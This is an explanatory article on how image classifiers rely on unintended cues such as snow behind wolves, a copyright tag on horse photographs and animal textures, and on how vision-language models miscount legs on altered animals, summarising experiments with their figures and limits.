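Photographs of animals contain cues that nobody chose, unlike the drawn pictures and planted cues in the earlier experiments. Wolves often live where it snows, so snow often appears in pictures of wolves. Anglers like to pose with their catch, so pictures of fish tend to include hands. Some photographers stamp their names on their pictures, and if many of the horse pictures in a collection come from one such photographer, the stamp becomes a cue for "horse".

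Changing one thing in a photograph is harder than in a drawing. To check whether a classifier relies on snow, a researcher has to find photographs of wolves without snow, or cut a wolf out of its picture and paste it onto another background. Pasting leaves unnatural edges and odd sizes, so some of the classifier's errors may come from the editing. An ordinary test doesn't reveal whether the classifier relies on snow, because the test photographs come from the same places and photographers as the training photographs.

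A background can also be useful evidence. Suppose a biologist has two automatic cameras, and nine out of ten animals are coyotes at one and bobcats at the other. A classifier that recognised only the hillside behind the animal would be right 90 percent of the time. That could help with blurred pictures from these two cameras, but it would be useless for a third camera on another hillside.

### Huskies and wolves

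In the best-known case, the classifier was bad by design. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, developed LIME, a method that explains a classifier's answer by marking the parts of the picture that contributed most to it. To test whether such explanations help people notice a bad classifier, they deliberately trained one with a known fault.

Researchers picked 20 photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They then trained a logistic regression classifier on the outputs of an early layer of Inception, a pretrained Google network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

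The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had labelled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". Ribeiro and colleagues asked whether the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. The researchers then showed the same photographs with explanations and asked again.

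| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the ten photographs twice without explanations. Some students might have thought of the snow on a second look, since both mistakes pointed to it.

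The experiment is good evidence that a classifier can learn to detect snow instead of wolves, because Ribeiro and colleagues knew about the fault and checked it on new photographs. But they chose the training photographs to produce this fault, so the experiment is no evidence that wolf classifiers trained on ordinary collections have it too.

### The tag on the horses

PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare classifiers, turned out to have an accidental fault. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers trained to recognise its 20 categories. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that describes small patches of a picture by their edges, combines the descriptions into one long list of numbers, and applies a linear rule to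 the list. The other was a deep network that was first trained on ImageNet.

The test scores gave no reason to suspect either classifier. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with horses above pictures without, was 80.5 percent for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6 percent for the network. Lapuschkin and colleagues then computed heatmaps, which mark the pixels that contributed most to an answer. For one horse photograph, the network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was brightest in the lower left corner, which had a small copyright tag. The researchers found such tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs, but nobody had noticed them when putting the collection together.

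A heatmap only suggests what a classifier uses, so they edited the pictures. Without the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they put the tag on a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, it classified the picture as a horse. The deep network's output barely changed when they removed the tag. These edits apply the paired inputs of the toy experiments to real photographs. They are convincing because the tag is small and covers no part of the horse, so removing it leaves the animal intact.

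The tag can't be the classifier's whole rule. Four fifths of the horse photographs don't have one, and a classifier that recognised only the tagged ones would have had a much lower average precision. To find the other cues, Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the heatmaps automatically into groups of similar ones. There were four groups:

- a horse and its rider
- hurdles and other things found at riding events
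- a tag in an upright picture
- a tag in a wide picture

The same classifier recognised boats mainly by the water in the lower part of the picture. In a picture of a shipwreck on land, it detected strong evidence against "boat" and labelled the picture "aeroplane".

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the Fisher vector classifier learned the tag and the network did not. The Fisher vector method divides each picture into areas, such as quarters, and keeps separate numbers for each, so the linear rule can put a large weight on the corner where the tag usually is, much as the fully connected network sorted stars and moons by position. The deep network had already been trained on ImageNet, which has categories such as "zebra" and "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse), so it only needed to adapt what it had learned. Since the two classifiers differed in both design and earlier training,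 the comparison can't show which difference kept the network from learning the tag.

The network, too, relied on an irrelevant cue, the filled-in borders of aeroplane pictures. It needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled the borders by repeating the pixels at the edge, which usually gave aeroplane pictures a plain blue strip. Changing how they filled the borders strongly affected the network's answers. They had looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories without noticing the problem, and found it only through the automatic sorting.

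### The angler's fingers

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, found another accidental cue with a network designed to be easy to inspect. Their BagNet computes evidence for each category from small patches of a picture, at most 33 pixels wide, and averages that evidence over the whole picture. Because the last steps are an average and a linear rule, the contribution of each patch can be calculated exactly. The version with the largest patches had the right category among its top five guesses for 87.6 percent of ImageNet pictures, although it does not use the arrangement of the patches.

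For each category, Brendel and Bethge listed the patches with the most evidence for it. For the tench, a large fish, these often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the tench pictures typically hold the fish up like a trophy. Popular retellings such as AI Weirdness' *When data is messy* (2020) made the example well known.

The fingers are weaker evidence than the horse tag, because Brendel and Bethge didn't remove them to see whether the answer changed. A BagNet also can't use the outline of a large fish, which doesn't fit into a patch, so fingers may matter more to it than to an ordinary network. There is some evidence that ordinary networks use similar parts of pictures. When Brendel and Bethge covered the patches that mattered most to a BagNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and other networks also became less confident in their answers. But this result combines many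 categories, and the deeper networks were less affected than VGG-16.

The same BagNets mostly ignored some backgrounds, such as the forest behind a deer. They also recognised flamingos by their beaks and easily confused them with storks, so even a feature of the animal itself can be a poor cue.

### Camera traps in known and new places

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes a picture when it detects heat or motion. Nobody chooses the moment or frames the animal, and the background hardly changes from one picture to the next. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used camera-trap pictures to measure how well a classifier works at locations it wasn't trained on. Their collection has 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 categories such as coyote and bobcat.

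They trained Inception-v3, a CNN pretrained on ImageNet, on pictures from ten locations, using only even days. They tested it on odd days at the same ten locations and on nine new ones. These are the error rates for pictures that contain an animal:

| | Known locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Only the box around the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The classifier made more than twice as many errors in new places as in known ones. The overall mix of species probably doesn't explain this, because it was similar in both tests. But each location had its own mix, as with the coyotes and bobcats, so recognising the place would have helped the classifier at the known locations.

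In the second row, cropping removes most of the background and cuts the gap between known and new places from 22 percentage points to 11. The remaining gap may come from background still inside the boxes or from differences between the cameras. Some use infrared light and others a white flash, and they photograph the animals from different distances and angles. The experiment clearly shows that the classifier generalizes poorly to new places, but not which cue is responsible. Beery and colleagues describe the change between places as one of background and lighting together.

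More training pictures from the same places helped little. Using all the training pictures instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy on cropped animals in new places only from 80.6 to 83.4 percent. The researchers estimate that a category needs about 10,000 training pictures to reach the same error rate in new places as 500 pictures give in known places. The estimate is rough because it comes from straight lines fitted to widely scattered points.

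Detecting animals carried over to new places better than identifying their species. Beery and colleagues also trained detectors, which draw a box around each animal, and the detectors' average precision fell only from about 77 to 71 percent in new places. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) report that a classifier's accuracy in a new region sometimes "falls off catastrophically", both because the background changes and because there are species the classifier has never seen. They therefore propose using one general animal detector everywhere and training a classifier on a smaller set of labelled pictures from each new region.

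Camera-trap pictures are still a standard test. *WildIng* (2026) uses the Southwest pictures and pictures from the African savanna to study how a change of region affects classifiers. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) lists camera traps as an application for image networks trained to ignore backgrounds.

### Cows on the beach and tanks in the forest

Beery and colleagues open their paper with three pictures of cows labelled by ClarifAI, a commercial service. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal. For another seaside picture, they included "mammal" but not "cow". These pictures are only an illustration, since three can't show how often such errors happen and they don't show the same cow in both settings. Researchers now often use cows on grass and camels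 on sand as a textbook example of a training problem.

A much older story has no known source. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. The network correctly classifies every photograph held back for testing, but does no better than chance on a new set. Then someone notices that the photographer had taken the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

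Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions of the story, the earliest in print from 1992. Depending on the version, the tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, the cue is the sky, the shadows or how the film was developed, and the date is anywhere from the 1960s to the Gulf War. None of the versions can be traced to a report of the experiment.

The tank story probably began with a question from the audience at a talk. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in 2013 that, about fifty years earlier, he had attended a talk about a network that detected tanks. He had objected that one picture was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dark. There is no sign that anyone confirmed this. Branwen thinks the talk was about a project of Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall,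 who published a paper on tank recognition in 1964. Their method used edges and removed the picture's overall brightness, so it probably couldn't have made this mistake. The Army then classified their final reports, so they couldn't publish later results that might have ended the rumour. The conclusion that the story is a legend doesn't depend on Branwen's conjecture that Fredkin's question was about this project.

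Branwen also argues that a modern CNN is unlikely to make the mistake, because engineers usually start from a network that already recognises edges and randomly vary the brightness of the training pictures. The first reason is doubtful, because the pretrained networks of Malhotra and colleagues still learned to go by brightness. So although the story is probably untrue, a network could well learn to go by the weather if nobody varied the brightness.

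The husky experiment seems to be turning into a similar story. Branwen quotes a 2017 article in which the network learns about the snow by accident. Even Lapuschkin and colleagues list it as an example of a network that learned an artefact, without mentioning that Ribeiro and colleagues had introduced the artefact deliberately.

Branwen recommends using real cases instead, two of which involve animals. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich had students photograph insects of 54 kinds in alcohol, one kind at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, a kind of heatmap, showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. In a competition to identify fish in photographs taken on fishing boats, a pretrained network did almost perfectly at first and then failed on the competition's own test pictures.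 The kind of fish could be predicted from the boat.

### How strong each case is

| Case | Origin of the cue | Evidence that the classifier used it |
|---|---|---|
| Snow behind wolves | Planted | The classifier sorted 60 new photographs by snow |
| Tag on horses | Accident | Removing the tag lost the horse, and adding it to a car produced one |
| Places in camera-trap pictures | Accident | Errors doubled in new places, but the exact cue is unknown |
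| Fingers around the tench | Accident | Fingers gave the most evidence, but nobody removed them |
| Bubbles around insects | Accident | A saliency map, described informally by the researcher |
| Beach behind cows | Unknown | Labels for three pictures |
| Weather behind tanks | Probably invented | None |

These examples are ordered by how certain it is that the classifier used the cue. The husky experiment comes first because the researchers planted the fault and knew what to look for. For the same reason, it is no evidence of how often classifiers pick up such cues by accident. The horse tag is the best single case of an accidental cue, but one case can't show how often this happens. To estimate a rate, researchers have to change the backgrounds of many pictures and test many models.

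### Background reliance in recent measurements

*Artificial Intelligence Takes Shortcuts Too* (2025), an article for young readers, gives anecdotal evidence from a test of an unnamed but widely used image-description website. The site correctly labelled a horse on grass and a camel in a desert. Given two pictures that each showed one horse and one camel, it reported two camels in the desert picture and two horses in the greener one. The article also cites a 2022 study in which several image classifiers were right more than 80 percent of the time on ordinary pictures but only 35 percent when the object was on a different background.

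ImageNet-9 is a standard test with nine broad categories. Researchers cut out the object and paste it onto the background of another picture, from either the same category or a random one. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) used it to test an image network trained on pictures and their captions. A linear classifier on top of this network was 96.96 percent accurate on the original pictures, 91.01 percent with backgrounds from the same category and 79.75 percent with backgrounds from a random one. Both altered versions involve cutting and pasting, so the 11-point difference between them is a reasonable estimate of the effect of a misleading background. Similar networks trained with two standard methods, InfoNCE and SigLIP, lost 6.57 and 7.03 points with backgrounds from the same category, slightly more than LeVLJEPA's 5.95.

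The broadest measurement is by Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, who tested 35 models, including CNNs, vision transformers and models trained on images and text. They cut objects out of ImageNet pictures, filled the holes to get 1,137 empty backgrounds, and pasted the objects onto backgrounds that suited them more or less well. To measure how well a background suits an object, they compared the object's category with the category that the background originally came from. A classifier's last layer has a list of weights for each category, like the lists for cat, chicken and dog in the four-pixel example. The distance between categories i and j, with lists uᵢ and uⱼ, is

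D(i, j) = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

The distance between two lists is 0 if they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Bersch and colleagues rescaled the distances and averaged them over ten classifiers. On this scale, a hen is close to other birds.

All 35 models became less accurate as the distance grew, losing about 9 to 19 percentage points between the best-suited and worst-suited backgrounds. The models were also about 12 to 16 points less accurate when objects appeared on a plain black, white or noisy background than in the original photographs. Bersch and colleagues use six models as representatives: ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16, DeiT-B/16, ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B3 and CLIP ViT-B/16. When shown only the background, these six still named the missing object correctly 13.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing among 1,000 categories.

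So these models mostly use the object, but the background also affects their accuracy. With natural scenes, accuracy mostly fell with distance, as expected, but with some backgrounds, more often ones of human surroundings, it rose. The curve also looked different when Bersch and colleagues took distances from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The decline therefore concerns categories that look alike to classifiers, not categories related in meaning more generally.

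They also looked for an explanation inside ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides each picture into patches. In some of the pictures it got wrong, many individual patches pointed to the right object. Using the patches to reorder the model's top answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points. They measured this on the same pictures they had used to develop the method, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. In most of the extra errors on unsuitable backgrounds, however, few patches pointed to the right object.

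All six representative models date from 2015 to 2021, before the measurement was made. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) tested LLaVA and InternVL, two models that answer questions about pictures in words, on objects with and without their surroundings. InternVL named 91 percent of objects correctly in the full scene and 76 percent when the surroundings were masked. LLaVA improved from 62 percent in the full scene to 71 percent without the surroundings, so the object's own background distracted it more than it helped.

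## Animal outline against animal skin

Snow, hurdles and copyright tags are all cues outside the animal. The animal itself has two more, its outline and the pattern of its skin or fur. In photographs these two almost always indicate the same animal, so an ordinary test can't show which one a classifier uses.

Jaguars, leopards and cheetahs differ in build as well as in their spots. A jaguar's spots form large rings with a dot inside, a leopard's form smaller rings, and a cheetah has plain dots. In 2015 a blogger suspected that networks that could tell the three apart were using only the spots, and gave CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, a photograph of a sofa with a leopard-print cover. CaffeNet classified it as "jaguar", ImageNet category 290. Commercial services made similar mistakes, though the blogger had turned the picture on its side for some of them.

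The blogger argued that leopard-print sofas are so rare that a network loses almost no accuracy by treating spots as proof of a cat. They also argued that small filters that collect spots from all over the picture work very well, because a cat's outline changes with every pose while its spots stay visible. Both explanations are plausible, but the post reported no test of the same sofa in a plain colour.

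### How to put an elephant's skin on a cat

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether classifiers rely more on shape or texture, using 1,280 images in which the two conflict. They made the images by style transfer, a method that redraws one picture in the visual style of another.

Style transfer uses a CNN that has already learned to classify photographs. A program runs two pictures through it, for instance a cat for the outline and a close-up of elephant hide for the skin. From the cat it records the feature maps of a higher layer, which still show roughly where each part of the cat lies. From the hide it records how strongly each pair of filters, i and j, responds in the same places:

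G(i, j) = sum over all positions p of Fᵢ(p) · Fⱼ(p)

Fᵢ(p) is the response of filter i at position p. Because the sum runs over all positions, G captures which patterns occur together but not where, much as global average pooling discards position. The program then uses gradient descent to change the pixels of a third picture, keeping the network's weights fixed, until the picture's feature maps resemble the cat's and its G values resemble the hide's.

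The outlines came from 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bear, elephant, bottle and car. The skins came from 48 texture pictures, three per category. For animals these were patches of skin or fur. For man-made things they were often many copies of the object side by side, such as rows of bottles for the "bottle" texture. Geirhos and colleagues used only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly before the outlines and skins were combined, so a network that misses the cat under the elephant skin had recognised the original cat photograph.

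ResNet-50 gave the elephant-skinned cat a 63.9 percent probability of being an Indian elephant, 26.4 percent of being an indri (a lemur) and 9.6 percent of being a black swan. That left about 0.1 percent for the other 997 categories, including every kind of cat. The model had given the same three answers in the same order for the hide alone.

### Shape bias and the answers it leaves out

An answer to a conflict image can match the outline, the skin or neither. Shape bias counts only the first two kinds:

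shape bias = outline answers / (outline answers + skin answers)

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, published the separate counts. Out of every 1,000 conflict images, their ResNet-50 assigned 117 to the outline's category, 484 to the skin's category, and 399 to some other category. Shape bias excludes the other answers, so it was 117 / (117 + 484), or 19.5 percent.

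Shape bias leaves out the images where a network names neither the outline nor the skin, so a network that is usually wrong can have the same score as an accurate one. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary networks that both have a shape bias of 80 percent. One names the outline in 80 percent of the images and the skin in 20 percent. The other names the outline in 8 percent and the skin in 2 percent, and is wrong about the rest.

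Shape bias can also rise when a network merely gets worse at textures. Hermann and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 with half of its pictures reduced to their edges, which raised its shape bias from 19.5 to 24.8 percent. The share of images where it named the outline rose only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent, while the share where it named the skin fell from 48.4 to 38.9 percent. If only the outline answers had changed, the shape bias would have been 20.9 percent.

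### People and four networks

Geirhos and colleagues showed the same images to people in a laboratory. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a flash of noise to interrupt processing, and participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. In the instructions, the researchers said there was no right or wrong answer and didn't mention shape or texture. Across nine experiments, 97 people gave 48,560 answers. The networks chose among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and the researchers translated each choice into one of the 16.

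| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The gap between people and networks is large enough to hold up despite most doubts about the measure, but the exact figures are less certain. Hermann and colleagues trained their own copies and got 28.2 percent for AlexNet and 11.2 percent for VGG16, with the networks in the same order. Geirhos and colleagues also say in a footnote that many of the images seemed hard to recognise for both people and networks.

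The researchers first tried simpler tests with black silhouettes and line drawings of the same objects, and the networks did much worse than people on both. But networks often fail on pictures that look very different from their training photographs, as silhouettes do, so those failures may have had little to do with shape. Conflict images at least keep the colours and fine detail of a photograph.

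### Training on painted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that ImageNet itself was the cause, since Brendel and Bethge had shown with their BagNets that small patches are enough to classify most of its pictures. They therefore made a second version, Stylized-ImageNet, by giving every photograph the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur's surface then has the texture of a painting and no longer helps to predict "lemur", while its outline mostly survives. They used a different style-transfer method from the one that produced the conflict images, so that a network couldn't do well on the test just by getting used to one method's artefacts.

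The table gives the share of pictures for which a ResNet-50 had the right category among its top five guesses.

| Training pictures | Tested on photographs | Tested on stylised pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| Stylised pictures | 82.6% | 79.0% |

After training on stylised pictures, the network could also classify photographs, but after training on photographs it could classify few stylised pictures. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 pixels scored 70.0 percent on photographs but only 10.0 percent when trained and tested on stylised pictures, so stylising removed most of the local cues.

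The ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81 percent, against 22 percent for the same architecture trained on ordinary photographs. It was also more accurate than the ordinary network under almost every distortion that Geirhos and colleagues tried, such as noise and low contrast, and did worse only on blurred pictures. But it was less accurate on ordinary photographs, where its top prediction was right 60.2 percent of the time instead of 76.1. A network trained on both kinds of picture and then a little longer on photographs alone reached 76.7 percent.

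Geirhos and colleagues attribute the network's robustness to its use of shape. That may be right, but stylising the images also shows the network a far wider variety of surfaces, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Where the preference for texture comes from

A network that can be taught to use outlines may still have a built-in bias towards texture. Hermann and colleagues tested for this by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on conflict pictures, once with the outline as the right answer and once with the texture. One set consisted of Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a different large letter, such as an H made of small Ts. The two cues differ only in size, which makes the comparison fair. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with fewer pictures and less training.

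So the architecture doesn't prevent a network from learning shape, and Hermann and colleagues went looking for the cause in the way people train on ImageNet. The largest effect came from data augmentation, the routine alteration of training pictures. The standard recipe cuts a random piece out of each photograph, covering anywhere from 8 to 100 percent of its area, and enlarges it to full size. A small piece can show plenty of fur but seldom a whole animal. When they trained on the centre of each photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 percent. Distorting colours, blurring and adding noise raised it too, and the effects added up:

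| ResNet-50 training | Names outline | Names skin | Neither | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random pieces | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| With colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 44.4% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Also with pieces of at least 64% of the area | 29.1% | 30.7% | 40.2% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Also with more frequent alterations and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 38.4% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

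Outline answers more than tripled here, so most of the rise in shape bias is real rather than a by-product of the ratio. But even the last network gave the outline answer in well under half of the images.

The training objective mattered much less. Hermann and colleagues compared ordinary labels with tasks that need no labels, such as predicting how far a picture has been rotated. Some of these tasks lowered the preference for texture and others raised it, but under every objective, and with every architecture, the networks still classified by texture most of the time. They also found that a separate classifier could extract more information about shape from a network's later layers than appeared in the network's own answers.

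The last column of the table shows that accuracy on ImageNet fell as shape bias rose, which may explain why the preference is so common. ImageNet has many breeds of dog, which share an outline but differ in their coats, so using fur helps a network classify these photographs accurately.

### Removing one cue at a time

Conflict images force a choice. A network may know the cat's outline perfectly well and still answer "elephant", and the test then records only the answer. Cue suppression avoids the contest by weakening one cue, leaving the others in place, and measuring how much accuracy drops. Researchers did this in 2025 with people and twelve networks, on pictures from 16 categories, and removed four kinds of cue:

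- global shape, by cutting the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the tiles
- local shape, by doing the same with a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels
- texture, by smoothing each surface while keeping the strong edges
- colour, by turning the picture grey

The table gives accuracy after each change as a fraction of accuracy on the unaltered pictures. A value of 1 means that losing the cue did not lower accuracy.

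| | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 | 0.969 |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 | 0.977 |
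| CLIP ViT (trained on pictures with captions) | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

The standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4 percent of the untouched pictures correctly. That fell to about 26 percent (0.276 × 95.4) with local shape removed, but only to about 76 percent with texture removed. The researchers concluded that CNNs have no inherent bias towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. A modern training recipe more than doubled the same architecture's score with local shape removed, which fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that training matters more than architecture.

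The result depends on the kind of picture. With medical images, networks' performance fell most when colour was removed. Removing texture lowered performance more for networks trained on aerial and satellite images than for those trained on everyday photographs.

Comparing the columns is risky because the 6-by-6 shuffle and the smoothing may not be equally strong. People also lost most from the shuffle, about 24 percent of their accuracy, compared with 2 percent from the smoothing. Comparing networks with people within a column is safer. The standard ResNet-50 is 49 points below people without local shape and 18 points below them without texture, so it depends more than people do on both. The researchers acknowledge that shuffling adds straight edges between the tiles and that smoothing leaves some texture behind.

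### Whether the two methods contradict each other

A conflict image tests which cue a network follows when two cues indicate different classes, while suppressing one cue and leaving the others in place measures how much the network relies on it. The same network can score high on texture with conflict images and high on local shape with suppression.

Suppose a network scores each class by adding 1 point for the overall outline, 4 for local parts such as eyes and ears, and 2 for the surface pattern. An ordinary picture of a cat gives "cat" 7 points. Removing the surface pattern lowers the score by 2 and removing the local parts lowers it by 4, so a suppression test would show that local shape matters most. Now suppose style transfer gives the cat elephant skin, replacing half of the local detail along with the surface. "Cat" keeps 1 + 2 = 3 points and "elephant" gets 2 + 2 = 4. The network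 classifies the image as an elephant, which counts as a preference for texture in the conflict test.

Style transfer probably carries over some shape along with the skin. Kim and colleagues found a correlation between how well many networks recognised each category's texture in the conflict images and how well they recognised plain silhouettes and edge drawings. The two should have been unrelated if the textures held no shape. The bottle texture, for example, is made up of many bottles, so it contains bottle outlines.

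The two camps therefore disagree partly about what to call texture. Geirhos and colleagues define texture by statistics that stay the same across a region, so they count an eye or a patch of wrinkles repeated across a surface as texture. The same feature can count as local shape in a suppression test. Both camps find that the standard ResNet-50 uses the whole outline less than people do. The suppression results don't fit the strong claim that such networks recognise objects by texture alone. A network that only tallied bits of surface should have lost little from the shuffling and a lot from the smoothing, but the standard ResNet-50 did the opposite.

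Kim and colleagues are dissatisfied with both methods. They asked 88 people to name the outline and the texture in conflict images, and found that people often disagreed about the texture. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.73 for outlines and 0.29 for textures. Kim and colleagues' own test shows shape and texture in separate pictures, from categories that people recognise easily by one or the other, such as hourglasses for shape and strawberries for texture. Instead of counting right answers, it uses the position of the right category in the network's full ranking of 1,000 labels:

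sensitivity = average of 1 / (rank of the right category)

A category ranked second contributes ½ and one ranked hundredth contributes 1/100, so a near miss counts for more than a wild guess. For the standard ResNet-50, texture's share of the two sensitivities was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. The 0.49 depends on which categories the team picked. Because no picture combines the two cues, the test measures what a network can recognise, not which cue wins when they conflict. Its advantage is that it gives each sensitivity separately. When Kim and colleagues stored networks' weights less and less precisely, down to 2 bits per number, shape bias on the conflict images rose. But sensitivity to both shape and texture had fallen, so the networks were getting worse.

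### Larger models

Kim and colleagues ran both tests on OpenCLIP models, trained on about two billion pictures with captions, and DINOv2 models, trained on 142 million pictures without labels. Both training sets are far larger than ImageNet. For each model, the researchers checked whether its preference for shape differed reliably from an even split. On conflict images, one of the three OpenCLIP models and all the DINOv2 models preferred shape. On Kim and colleagues' own test, every model did. These results don't measure how strong the preference is.

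Size alone does not explain the differences in the suppression results. The ViT and the CLIP ViT both have 86.6 million weights, but with local shape removed the ViT kept 0.636 of its accuracy and the CLIP ViT kept 0.758. The CLIP model, which was trained on captioned pictures, came within half a point of people. Captions may push a network towards whole objects, because people describing a photograph tend to mention the dog and not its fur.

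### Counting the legs of altered animals

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, can also use facts learned from text, such as that dogs have four legs. Nearly every photographed dog does have four legs, so a model can pass any ordinary test of leg counting with a shortcut: recognise the animal and give the usual number.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) built the shifted test in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They had an image generator draw 91 animals from the side and then add a leg to each, which gave 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. People checked every picture. The team altered logos in a similar way, for instance by giving the Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and used code to add or remove stripes and stars on national flags. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

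On unaltered pictures, all five models that Vo and colleagues tested gave the right count every time. These are the results on the altered ones:

| Model | Animal legs | Shoe logos (Adidas and Nike) | Flag stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 5.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.0% | 8.2% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.5% | 25.4% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 0.9% | 21.0% | 4.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.2% | 27.5% | 7.1% |
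| Average | 2.1% | 17.6% | 4.5% |

About 94 percent of the wrong answers about legs gave the animal's usual number. Vo and colleagues also tested altered chess positions, game boards, patterned grids and optical illusions, and average accuracy over all seven kinds of test was 17.05 percent. The illusions raised that average because they were yes-or-no questions, on which guessing scores 50 percent. Without them, the average is 11.4 percent.

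Telling the models to rely only on what was visible raised the overall average by just 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7. Removing the background, or changing it for the drawn pictures, helped far more, raising accuracy from 17 to 38 percent. So the surroundings encourage the stock answer here, as they did with the horses and camels.

The models might have failed because their vision encoders, which turn pictures into numbers for the language part, did not detect the extra leg. To test this, Vo and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the encoder output of a small model, LLaVA-OneVision. The regression distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.3 percent accuracy. The complete model was right 49.7 percent of the time, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for 99.4 percent of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the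 encoder detects the extra leg but the language part overrides that information.

There are two reasons for caution. The five-legged animals went through an extra round of editing, and the regression's test pictures were made the same way as its training pictures, so the regression may have learned traces of the editing instead of legs. The complete model was also right only 65.5 percent of the time when it had to tell four plain rectangles from five, where no prior knowledge could mislead it, so poor counting may also contribute to its errors on legs.

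Small models trained specifically to count or point at things provide better evidence that the leg pictures are readable. Moondream-2B got 74.4 percent of the altered animals right, and Molmo-7B got 45.8 percent. GPT-5, which Vo and colleagues added later, got only 4.8 percent right on legs. It got 30.7 percent over all seven kinds of picture, mostly because of the chess positions.

### Altered pictures and the models of 2026

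Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (*CounterCount*, 2026) repeated the idea with newer models and 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair shows the same subject in the same scene, once normal and once with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. They kept most of the numbers small so that wrong answers were unlikely to come from difficulty in counting.

| | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
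|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | not given separately | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | not given separately | 62.1% |

The questions had four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent, and these figures can't be compared directly with those of Vo and colleagues. But when the models had to fill in the number themselves, their average score on altered pictures was only a little lower, at 46.8 percent. In about 77 percent of the errors, the models gave the usual number. They did so for about two thirds of the pictures with a part missing, but for only 22 to 36 percent of those with parts added, so a three-legged dog is harder for them than a five-legged one.

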